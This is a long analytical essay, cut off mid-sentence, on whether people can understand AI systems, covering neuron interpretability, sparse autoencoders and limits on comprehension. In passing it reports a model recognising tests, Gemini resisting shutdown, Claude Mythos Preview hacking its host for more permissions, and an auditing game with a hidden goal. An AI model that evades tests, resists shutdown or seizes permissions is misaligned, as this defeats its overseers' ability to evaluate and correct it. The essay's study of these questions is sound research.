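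Large AI models have far more possible inputs, so knowing where to look helps more. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most of them succeeded, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. This fits the DeepMind team's experience that autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, though probes are better at detecting a concept researchers have already chosen.

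The contest was easier than a real investigation would be, because the teams had a collection of the model's training documents and a small fraction of these were obviously suspicious. Some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of those documents. Reading the chain of thought can also suggest what to test, as it did with Gemini's resistance to shutdown, but only if the text reflects what the model is doing. Understanding the model's computation is therefore one of several sources of good tests, and it matters more as the others become less dependable.

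### Understanding as the aim of science

A more radical case against the first premise comes from science, where some people suspect that the demand for understanding could hold back discovery. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that early AI programs in physics looked for explicit equations, while many of the best-known recent successes, such as Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, predict accurately without giving any. They consider that AI systems might make discoveries using new kinds of mathematics that the systems could pass on to each other but not explain to people. Human attempts to understand would then "just slow down progress". There are small precedents in some experiments where AI agents that had to cooperate drifted away from ordinary language and developed codes suited to their task.

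If this happened, a laboratory that waited for its physicists to follow each step could fall behind one that just tested the predictions. The delay would be hardest to justify when tests are cheap and the results are urgent, such as when a system is designing drugs for an epidemic.

Shalyt and colleagues reply that physics will still need explicit theories that experiments can refute. They draw on the philosopher Mario Bunge, who argued that a theory relating only inputs to outputs lacks "conceptual handles" that people can question or prove wrong. The failure of an explicit theory can be more informative. When a weather model makes a bad forecast, engineers can retrain it, but they can't tell from the error which assumption about the atmosphere to give up.

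This is a good reason to want theories, but it doesn't show that humans have to understand them. AI systems could propose explicit theories, design experiments to test them and discard the ones that fail, without physicists understanding any of it. One can object to this only by claiming that human understanding is part of the purpose of science.

Like de Regt and Dieks, Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, and his colleagues imagine an oracle that is always right. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022), they argue that scientists would be glad to have the oracle but not satisfied with it. Similarly, a computer might find the best material yet for storing energy, and that material could transform batteries without adding to chemists' understanding. Chemists would understand more if they could use the principle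 behind the material elsewhere without running the computer again.

Computer simulations of ammonia under high pressure led to an advance of this kind. Researchers expected the molecules, each with one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms, to pack together densely. The simulations instead showed alternating layers, with two hydrogen atoms per nitrogen in one layer and four in the next. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a transfer of charged particles familiar from the chemistry of acids and bases. Scientists can now apply the idea to other materials at high pressure without running a simulation, which meets the criterion of intelligibility that Krenn and colleagues take from de Regt and Dieks.

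Krenn now expects physicists to face solutions they can't understand, probably soon, and calls this the "dystopia of future science". According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Krenn finds this unacceptable because physicists are supposed to be able to explain all of nature from first principles. However, Krenn thinks that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

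If physics aims at human understanding, correct answers that nobody understands can't fulfil that aim. But physics has other aims too, and a patient or a battery manufacturer may reasonably care more about those. Krenn's view also supports the first premise only partly, because physicists want to understand nature, and they need to understand a network's computation mainly when it contains a pattern that nobody has written down elsewhere. This may be true of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

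The first premise therefore holds only for some purposes, and even then people often need to understand much less than the full mechanism.

| Purpose | Understanding needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Using an output | None of the computation, if people can check the output itself. Otherwise, a well-founded estimate of how often such outputs are right. | A proof checker or an experiment gives the same verdict whatever produced the output. |
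| Certifying a system | Prediction of its outputs, if tests resemble use. If it can recognise tests, also the effects of interventions, and the mechanism where a rare failure would be disastrous. | Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect record in tests that it could recognise. |
| Predicting behaviour in new conditions | The mechanism of the relevant parts, or a compressed account that covers the new conditions. | A track record contains no cases from conditions that nobody has tried. |
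| Repairing a fault | The effects of interventions on whatever causes the fault. | A clearer instruction was enough for Gemini, but the same remedy did not always work on other models. |
| Learning from the system | A compressed account that people can apply without exact calculation. | Chemists can use spontaneous ionisation in new cases without a simulation, but an oracle's answers would leave them dependent on the oracle. |

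## How much of today's networks can be read

Some of these purposes require knowing a system's mechanism, or at least how it reacts when someone changes a part. The second premise is that present methods don't provide this knowledge and that more work with them won't either. For years, the main reason to believe this was that individual neurons seemed to make no sense. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the original evidence for that view, argued that the evidence was a mistake.

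### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that runs out of neurons stops grouping related things together and starts combining unrelated things that seldom interfere with each other, such as cats and cars. If almost any other pairing would have worked as well, the pairing doesn't help researchers understand how the network handles either one, and they have to separate the two before they can study them.

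Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this could happen. One is illustrated by a network with two neurons and two features. "Cat" makes both neurons equally positive, while "car" makes the first positive and the second negative. Each neuron reacts to both cats and cars, but the network has as many neurons as features, and the features never interfere. Adding the two activations gives a reading for "cat", and subtracting the second from the first gives one for "car". Researchers would have to find the right combinations, but they wouldn't have to separate overlapping features. Alternatively, a network may store features as something other than directions in its activations, or it may build its representations from parts without having separate features.

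*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Explanations based on its neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. This is a reason not to interpret AlexNet one neuron at a time. It isn't evidence that AlexNet stores more features than it has neurons, because a layer never has more principal components than neurons.

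### What sparse autoencoders do, and why hopes for them faded

Researchers who believed in superposition needed a way to undo it, and from 2023 most of them used sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder takes a list of activations $x$ and computes a much longer list $f$, whose entries are

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x - b_i).$$

Here $e_i \cdot x$ measures how far the activations point along an arrow $e_i$, and $b_i$ is a threshold. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations as $\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i$, a sum of arrows $d_i$ in the amounts given by $f$. Training adjusts the arrows and thresholds to make

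$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

as small as possible. The first term is the error in the copy. The second is a charge for every entry above zero, so the cheapest solution uses few entries at a time.

The small network that stores five features in two dimensions shows how this can work. Suppose each entry's arrow points along one feature and each threshold is 0.31. When one feature is present alone, its reading is 1, and subtracting the threshold leaves an entry of 0.69. Its neighbours' readings are 0.31, which the threshold reduces to zero. An arrow of length 1.45 then scales the 0.69 back to 1. The autoencoder has replaced two numbers that are hard to interpret with five, only one of which isn't zero.

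In this example somebody already knew there were five features. For a real model nobody knows the number, so researchers have to choose the length of the list. With a longer list, an autoencoder may split "dog" into breeds, and with a shorter one it may merge dogs with wolves. The training objective also doesn't measure what the network does with the activations next, so an autoencoder can get a good score with a division that the network doesn't use.

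Early results from using autoencoders on a model with only 512 neurons included a feature that seemed to represent God. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2024 and 2025 people were disappointed with the method's results on real language models. Different teams found different features in the same model. A feature labelled "God" might turn out to respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to God. Autoencoders could even find plausible features in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

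Researchers also couldn't always predict what changing a feature would do, even when its label made sense. Astral Codex Ten describes tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that sometimes hacked the computer it was running on to get more permissions. An autoencoder showed that features for security risks and unsafe code were active at these moments. Blocking those features, which looked like a remedy, made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to conclude that it *shouldn't* do things that were security risks.

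AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* generalises from this kind of history, arguing that fifteen years of well-funded projects have produced a series of exciting findings, none of which has held up. If that's right, the second premise looks strong, since people have already tried adding labour. But autoencoders failed only at untangling networks. If the networks weren't tangled in the first place, that failure is little evidence about how other methods will do.

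### Olah's curve

Even if researchers can read today's networks, they may not be able to read stronger ones. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) describes Olah's conjecture that as models get stronger, they become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. The simplest models would be easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones would be confusing because they lack the capacity to represent a concept properly and use fragments of it instead. Around human performance, models would acquire crisp concepts much like people's own, but beyond that their abstractions would become "increasingly alien".

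The evidence for the rise was that better image classifiers seemed to have more human concepts. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post a year or so later, didn't think this was strong evidence, because nobody knew how the networks constructed these supposed concepts. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. For example, neuroscientists can't recover most human concepts from the wiring of a brain. Go was a discouraging test case, because Filan knew of no new knowledge of the game that had come from looking inside Go programs. Programs stronger than any human had changed how people play, but players had learned from the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning.

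Asked where AlphaGo Zero, one of these programs, would be on the curve, Olah speculated that it must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could still understand them with effort. Olah expected the curve's final descent to be gradual, because the abstractions would still be very useful to anyone who absorbed them, but absorbing them would take "more and more effort". If so, researchers could get by on more labour for some time before they needed anything else.

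### The case that networks are already clean

The October 2026 essay returns to InceptionV1. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained it with the same data and at the same size, but with later improvements to the architecture designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. On this account, faults in the design caused the old layer's confusion, and weak tools made it look worse than it was.

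Cammarata then trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. Even the smallest networks were legible, but their concepts were coarser. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has neurons for many specific cars. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons causes tangling, since the smallest networks should then be the most tangled. It also counts against part of Olah's curve, because a network with too little capacity apparently doesn't have to be confusing.

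The essay also reinterprets the classic examples. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. Another example was a circuit Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought this stored the car feature where later neurons could recover it. But no later neuron does, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

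For most of the remaining cases, the essay proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns new patterns during training by extending ones it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata also studied language models. Many newer ones have neurons that compute two weighted sums of their inputs and multiply them together, after passing one sum through a function that nearly blocks it when it's negative:

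$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x).$$

Positive and negative values of the activation $a$ can mean different things, so Cammarata counts each sign of each neuron separately, as a "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, often with minor, related ones. About 7 per cent had two related functions, and researchers didn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, an automated interpretability project that Cammarata started at OpenAI reported that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its loosest measure.

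The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures measure different things. The models changed, the tools improved, and the standard became easier to meet, because a neuron can have one main job without having a description that predicts its activations. But some of the improvement in tools was real. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs until researchers noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The old tool had missed this because it looked only at the words that came before.

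Cammarata says the exact figure depends on where one sets the threshold. The *Titanic* neuron also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, and whether that is still one job is a matter of taste. The idea of related offshoots is also rather flexible, because a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two things after the fact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call such an explanation too easy to vary. But recursive generalization does make a prediction that could fail, which is that each new offshoot appears close to something the neuron already detects. Cammarata followed the least legible neurons in an InceptionV1 retrained with its original architecture and found that their new offshoots did appear close to what they already detected.

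Chris Potts of Stanford University told *MIT Technology Review* that the essay was little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. But in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts calls the field's pace of innovation "incredible" and says its success stories are multiplying. A hunch about neurons needs tests that other people can repeat, and many such tests appeared in November.

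### Testing what the labels predict

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's companion paper, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons, or experts. For each piece, the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, its error in predicting text, rose by 2.9 per cent.

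Loss falls very slowly as developers use more computing power for training, so even a rise of 2.9 per cent can matter. By one common rule of thumb, loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so a rise of 2.9 per cent corresponds to training with only a little over half the computing power. The weak activations are therefore not just noise, though they matter less than one would expect from how many there are.

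Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its firings by these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and the researchers tested these in several ways:

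| Test | Result | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text | Whether it can separate the right passages from similar ones |
| The researchers switch the neuron off and put in activations simulated from the description | The simulation repairs 73% of the repairable damage | What the neuron does when it fires weakly |
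| A model writes new text designed to excite the neuron | The neuron fires more strongly than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) | Whether the neuron also responds to something the description omits |

The first test is the easiest, because the explanation "mentions Colorado" will distinguish a passage about Denver from a random paragraph even if the neuron also fires for Utah. Passing the third is more impressive because the text is new, so nobody could do it just by summarising the examples they had seen.

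An AI agent can probably find a plausible label for nearly anything, so these results need a control. The paper's analysis of what neurons compute includes random-direction baselines, which repeat the analysis on arbitrary mixtures of neurons. If these mixtures had equally few modes and were equally easy to describe, the results would show that the method's standards are too loose, not that neurons are special. The gap between neurons and random directions is therefore better evidence for Cammarata's thesis than any percentage for neurons alone.

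*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a description of a network has to work on unfamiliar inputs, not only on the sort of text researchers used to write it, because people want interpretability mainly for situations that nobody anticipated. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings hold for those companies' models, whose architectures are secret. Outsiders can't check whether the unreleased model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem is well past the point where Olah expected abstractions to become alien.

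Goodfire isn't alone in thinking neurons are good units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that explaining a model with neurons takes no more active parts than explaining it with autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the John who wrote a Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

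### Labelled neurons and an unexplained whole

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote in response to Cammarata's essay that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. This figure and an audit's finding that 90 per cent of poles have one main job can both be right, because they may measure different things. Someone can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still be unable to explain how the neurons together produce a single answer.

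For example, Nanda and colleagues had simple formulas for most of the 512 neurons in the small adding network, but they had no correct explanation of how the neurons worked together to add.

In a language model the number of neurons involved is far larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In every family of ordinary models, which don't divide their neurons among experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about twenty times as many.

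| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, a person trying to explain why the model produced one token would start with 286,000 labels. They would also need to know which neurons affected which others, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs don't matter, but the labels don't identify the ones that do. By this measure, larger models are becoming easier to read one neuron at a time but harder to read as a whole, and Olah's single curve for legibility can't describe both trends.

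inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline number depends on what one counts. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it is always active. If its neurons count too, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8. Ranking all the neurons together brings the number it needs down to 12 per cent.

Language models also contain attention heads, not just neurons, and some concepts may exist only as combinations of neurons. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects that no single tool will be enough, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Balsam considers the layers of neurons fairly tractable already but thinks attention needs a different method. Goodfire has also found concepts in vision models that take up several dimensions. In one case, the activations for a walking wolf moved just as the animal did, so the model was apparently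 tracking the wolf's parts and position together. A list of labelled neurons would describe that poorly. Cammarata agrees that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question, and has said that some readers took the essay's claims too far.

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, which fits Nanda's view that interpretability should be judged by whether it helps with particular tasks. By that standard, results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were more useful for finding things nobody had labelled. They helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in altered models. They also helped show that most of the tested methods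 for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it, which a test of the model's answers could easily have missed.

### A shortage of labour or of concepts

Cammarata proposes what the essay calls "rapid normal science", in which researchers and large numbers of AI agents study neurons and circuits directly. The field has long used the concepts of neuron and circuit, and has long switched parts off to see what happens. If this programme succeeds, the obstacle was mostly a shortage of labour, made worse by a mistaken focus on autoencoders. The bolder half of the second premise would then be false, and the argument for new intellectual tools would fail. People would still need to organise and check an enormous amount of work, but they could do it with existing concepts.

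"Pole", "mode" and "recursive generalization" are refinements of the kind any active field produces in a good year. A defender of the second premise could argue that they are new concepts, without which the neurons would still look like a mess, but counting them as new tools would make the premise trivial.

Understanding the parts of a network may not be enough to understand the whole. In 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Forty years of further work have shown what many of the individual neurons do, but biologists still can't work out most of the worm's behaviour from the diagram. AI researchers have big advantages over them, since they can record every activation exactly and repeat any experiment as often as they like. But the systems they study have thousands of times as many neurons, and there is no agreed way to get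 from descriptions of the neurons to a short account of what the system is doing.

As more neurons get labels, it should become clearer whether the shortage is of labour or of concepts. If labour is missing, each new behaviour should take less work to explain than the last, because researchers will keep finding circuits they already know. If concepts are missing, explanations will stay about as long as the computations they describe, no matter how many neurons have good labels.

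## Limits on what people can comprehend

If interpretability lacks concepts and not just labour, people can fill the gap only if human minds can form those concepts. The third premise, that new intellectual tools can extend human comprehension, assumes that they can. But no amount of training or better notation would teach a cat quantum theory, and people might be similarly unable to understand the most advanced AI.

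### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of it. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats can't, but presumably not the property of being an electron. Human minds are also products of biology, so McGinn sees no reason to expect that they can grasp everything. The linguist Noam Chomsky had already similarly distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they will never solve.

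A property can be real even if people are cognitively closed to it. Ultraviolet light, for example, existed before anyone could detect it. McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness without any miracle, but that people will never be able to conceive of it. He compares people working on the problem to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. The comparison is slightly misleading, since some five-year-olds grow up to understand relativity.

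It is hard to tell closure from ordinary ignorance. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume believed people do. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom. It might still notice that boiling and freezing needed an explanation, and it would then stay puzzled forever. This would presumably feel much like being puzzled by a problem that somebody will solve next year. McGinn concedes that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He also concedes that John Locke now looks wrong to have thought that the true science of matter was beyond people.

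People can comprehend the arithmetic in a neural network, because anyone who can add and multiply has the necessary concepts. But on Olah's definition, a network can also have features that no human language has a word for, and some of these might be properties that people can't form a concept of. Even then, researchers could record when such a feature is active and find out what the network does with it, much as physicists study light they can't see. McGinn accepts that instruments overcome this sort of limit for the senses, and the third premise is that something similar is possible for concepts.

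People can also find a theory baffling and still be able to understand it. Nobody can picture a space of ten dimensions, but mathematicians prove theorems about such spaces and often know roughly what to expect before they calculate. By de Regt's criterion of intelligibility, they understand these spaces well enough. A cat's trouble with quantum theory is more basic, because it can't represent what the theory is about. People have no example of a theory they can't comprehend in this stronger sense, but they wouldn't expect to have one, because they couldn't state it.

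### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, argues that people can understand anything that can be explained. The forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if the brain is limited only in speed and memory, computers can make up for that, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that people lack some quality of mind that no added machinery could supply, Deutsch considers the claim "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

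Deutsch's answer about speed and memory relies on the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. An old laptop can do everything that a supercomputer does, only more slowly. In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch said that brains are universal in the same sense. If some superior mind had a special organ for a kind of insight that people lack, that organ would itself be a computer, so engineers could build a device that did the same job and connect it to a human brain.

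The charge of supernaturalism is less convincing, at least against McGinn, who insists that consciousness has a natural explanation and allows that other minds might grasp it. But Deutsch makes a fair point about the burden of proof. Anyone can say that an unsolved problem might be insoluble. To be worth taking seriously, the claim needs an account of *why* a solution is impossible, like the mathematical proofs that no procedure can settle certain questions. McGinn tries to give such an account for consciousness by arguing that neither introspection nor the study of the brain could supply the missing concept. It's hard to see how that argument would apply to a neural network, which people can examine without introspection.

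Commenters on the post dispute a different step, the inference that someone who can run a program can also understand it. One mentions the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value for the inputs 5 and 5 has far too many digits to write down in the universe. With an endless notebook and endless time, the commenter could calculate this value by following the rules, but would still have little grasp of it. Another points out that a kindergarten child could learn to manipulate the symbols of formal logic without any idea of the reasons for the rules, and couldn't work out a forgotten rule again.

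Einstein supposedly said that "my pencil and I" were cleverer than he was alone. The second commenter attributes this to the important results going back into Einstein's head, where he could reason further with them. This seems to distinguish a tool that extends someone's understanding from one that only does a job for them.

The philosopher Andy Clark expects more from tools. He argues that a cat is stuck with the mind it was born with, but people make tools for thinking and use them to make better ones, repeatedly turning themselves into new kinds of thinking systems. He counts groups of people working with AI among these systems and sees no fixed limit to what they could understand. He also considers the objection that people might gain increasing control over things without a satisfying sense of why their methods work. Quadcopters, small aircraft with four rotors, are a mild example.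 Stephen Wolfram writes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) that people never managed to fly them until digital controllers took over most of the work. With a controller, a pilot can fly a quadcopter very well without learning to balance four rotors.

If we attribute understanding to the whole system of people and machines, the third premise becomes easy to satisfy, but that understanding may no longer serve the purposes in the first premise. Overseers who want to know whether an AI system is deceiving them gain little from being part of the larger system if all its knowledge is in the machines.

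Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from history instead. In *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that claims of ineffability have "an extremely poor track record in the sciences". As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle" beyond physical and chemical forces. Fire and the stars once seemed just as mysterious. But this record is bound to look one-sided, because every solved mystery counts against ineffability and no unsolved one can count for it while somebody may still solve it.

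Their argument from regularity is better. Fire breaks out in many places and burns in much the same way each time, which suggests that it has a fairly compact explanation. Last week's winning lottery numbers show no such regularity. Intelligence looks more like fire, because the brains that evolved when people were making handaxes could also design nuclear reactors without evolving a special part to do it.

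This gives some reason to expect that intelligence has general principles, but not that people can understand any particular network. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves doubt that a large language model must have a complete, short description, since the machinery behind a single behaviour might be in a thousand places. They compare this to a burning log. People understand what fire is and can put it out, but nobody can say which splinter will become the first ember to float away. Predicting whether one particular model will deceive its users in one rare situation may be similarly difficult.

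### A proof that takes a thousand lifetimes

Deutsch accepts that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve, and tells Patel that one should keep limits of time and memory separate from universality. This is reasonable in the theory of computation, but the third premise is about people, so the shortness of human life matters.

If an AI system produced a proof 2.5 trillion words long, in which every step was easy, a person would need a thousand lifetimes to read it. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) cites an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for nonfiction, and at that speed someone who reads for eight hours a day for 60 years gets through about 2.5 billion words. By McGinn's definition people aren't closed to any part of the proof, and by Deutsch's argument anyone could follow it if they had the time, but nobody will live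 that long. A thousand people could each read a thousandth of it and check that part, but none of them would understand why the theorem was true, and a proof checker would do the checking better.

Deutsch proposes making people think a thousand times faster, but nobody yet knows how. A shorter proof would help sooner, and there might be one. In 1936 Kurt Gödel showed that some theorems have only enormously long proofs in one system of logic but short proofs in a stronger one. So a long first proof is poor evidence that a theorem is beyond human comprehension. But a given theorem may not have a short proof in any system that people understand.

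### Computational irreducibility

Some processes may have no shortcut at all. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. Wolfram's best-known example, called rule 30, is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. To get the new value of a cell, look at the cell and its right-hand neighbour. If either is 1, write the opposite of the left-hand neighbour. Otherwise, copy the left-hand neighbour. Starting from a single 1 surrounded by zeros, the first four rows are:

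```
   1
  111
 11001
1101111
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and continues in a way that looks random. Wolfram conjectured that nobody can find its millionth entry with much less work than calculating all the rows before it. But a few things about the millionth row are easy to predict. For example, it must begin with two 1s, like every row after the first, because the cells to the left of the pattern are all 0. Wolfram calls such regularities "pockets of computational reducibility" and argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many. On this view, scientific progress consists of finding more of them.

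Rule 30 can be described completely in three sentences, but it fails de Regt's test of intelligibility because people who know the rule can't foresee most of its consequences without exact calculation. A telephone directory has the opposite problem, since looking up a number is quick but no short description contains all the numbers. A trained network could be hard to understand for either reason or both.

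Wolfram is fairly hopeful that trained neural networks contain something for people to find. A brain reduces a huge amount of information to a few decisions. It can't simulate the whole world in detail, so it has to exploit regularities, and neural networks that do similar work should have to exploit them too. But these regularities are in the world, and a network could exploit a simple one through a very messy computation. Wolfram himself says that most of the brain activity beneath conscious thought shows little regularity that anyone can detect.

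Wolfram also expects minds larger than ours to use many more regularities than people can. A human language has perhaps 30,000 common words, while today's neural networks can easily form millions of clusters of activations that work like concepts. A larger mind could probably give people a simplified version of its thoughts, but they might still miss most of what mattered, much as a dog listening to a conversation about philosophy recognizes only an occasional word.

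### How long a complete explanation must be

In the theory of computation, the Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program that prints them is much shorter than the digits themselves. No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, but mathematicians can still prove things about it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) applied this measure to explanations of AI systems, and required an explanation both to approximate the system and to be interpretable.

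Suzuki and Wang use it to prove what they call a quadrilemma, a set of four conditions that cannot all hold at once:

- The AI system works in a complex environment, where even the shortest descriptions of the right outputs are long.
- The system performs well, which means that it gives the right outputs a high probability.
- People can interpret the explanation of the system. Suzuki and Wang replace this with a weaker condition, that the explanation is short, because nobody can interpret an explanation that is too long to read.
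- The explanation is completely faithful, in the sense that a fixed set of rules is enough to calculate from it, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability of every output.

Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the system gives output $y$ for input $x$, and let $e_x$ be a completely faithful explanation of what it does with $x$. The explanation has $|e_x|$ characters, each of which takes up at most $L$ bits. Let $C(y \mid x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $y$ when given $x$. Then

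$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + L|e_x| + 2\log_2\big(L|e_x| + 1\big) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the input or the output. The first term measures how surprising the system finds the output, and is zero if the system was certain of it. The second is the length of the explanation in bits, and the third is small by comparison. If the right output is complex and the system gives it a high probability, the explanation has to be long. The same inequality holds for averages over all inputs and outputs.

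The proof uses the explanation to encode the output. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the probability of every possible output, then assign short codes to likely outputs and long codes to unlikely ones, so that the code for $y$ has about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits. Anyone else with the explanation can decode it to recover $y$. The explanation and the code together therefore describe $y$, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest description of $y$. The logarithmic term in the bound accounts for marking where the explanation ends and the code begins, and the constant accounts for the fixed programs that do the encoding and decoding.

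Suppose the only correct answer to a question is a particular string of 10,000 random digits, or about 33,000 bits. A network that always gives this answer must store the digits in some form, and any explanation that lets a reader calculate the answer must contain them too. At 7 bits per character, the explanation needs at least about 4,700 characters. The theorem still applies to a longer but more orderly explanation, because if the order made it easy to follow, somebody could use the same order to shorten it.

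The result only weakly limits explanations of a single output. An output is never much more complex than its own length, because one can describe it by writing it out, so the theorem never requires more than about a page of explanation for a one-page answer. The limit becomes serious when a single explanation has to cover everything the system does. If the right answers to a million questions contain a billion bits that nobody could derive from the questions, a complete explanation of a system that answers them well must have nearly a billion bits. Much of this length might be stored facts. People understand how a telephone directory works without knowing the numbers in it, and someone who knows how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin doesn't need a list of all the other capitals.

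The complexity of a language model's environment is also uncertain, and Suzuki and Wang admit that nobody can calculate it. They argue that there probably isn't a short program that writes good text, because no program did so until large language models arrived. This history is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't prove that no such program exists.

The theorem also ignores how long a calculation takes, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation. In Go, for example, "Try every possible continuation to the end of the game, and choose the move with the best guaranteed result" is a complete description of perfect play, but following it would take far longer than the age of the universe. Under the quadrilemma, a perfect Go player could therefore have a short and completely faithful explanation that taught human players almost nothing.

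### Counting descriptions

A simpler argument starts from the number of descriptions that exist. There is one description with no bits, there are two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on. The number with $n$ bits or fewer is therefore at most

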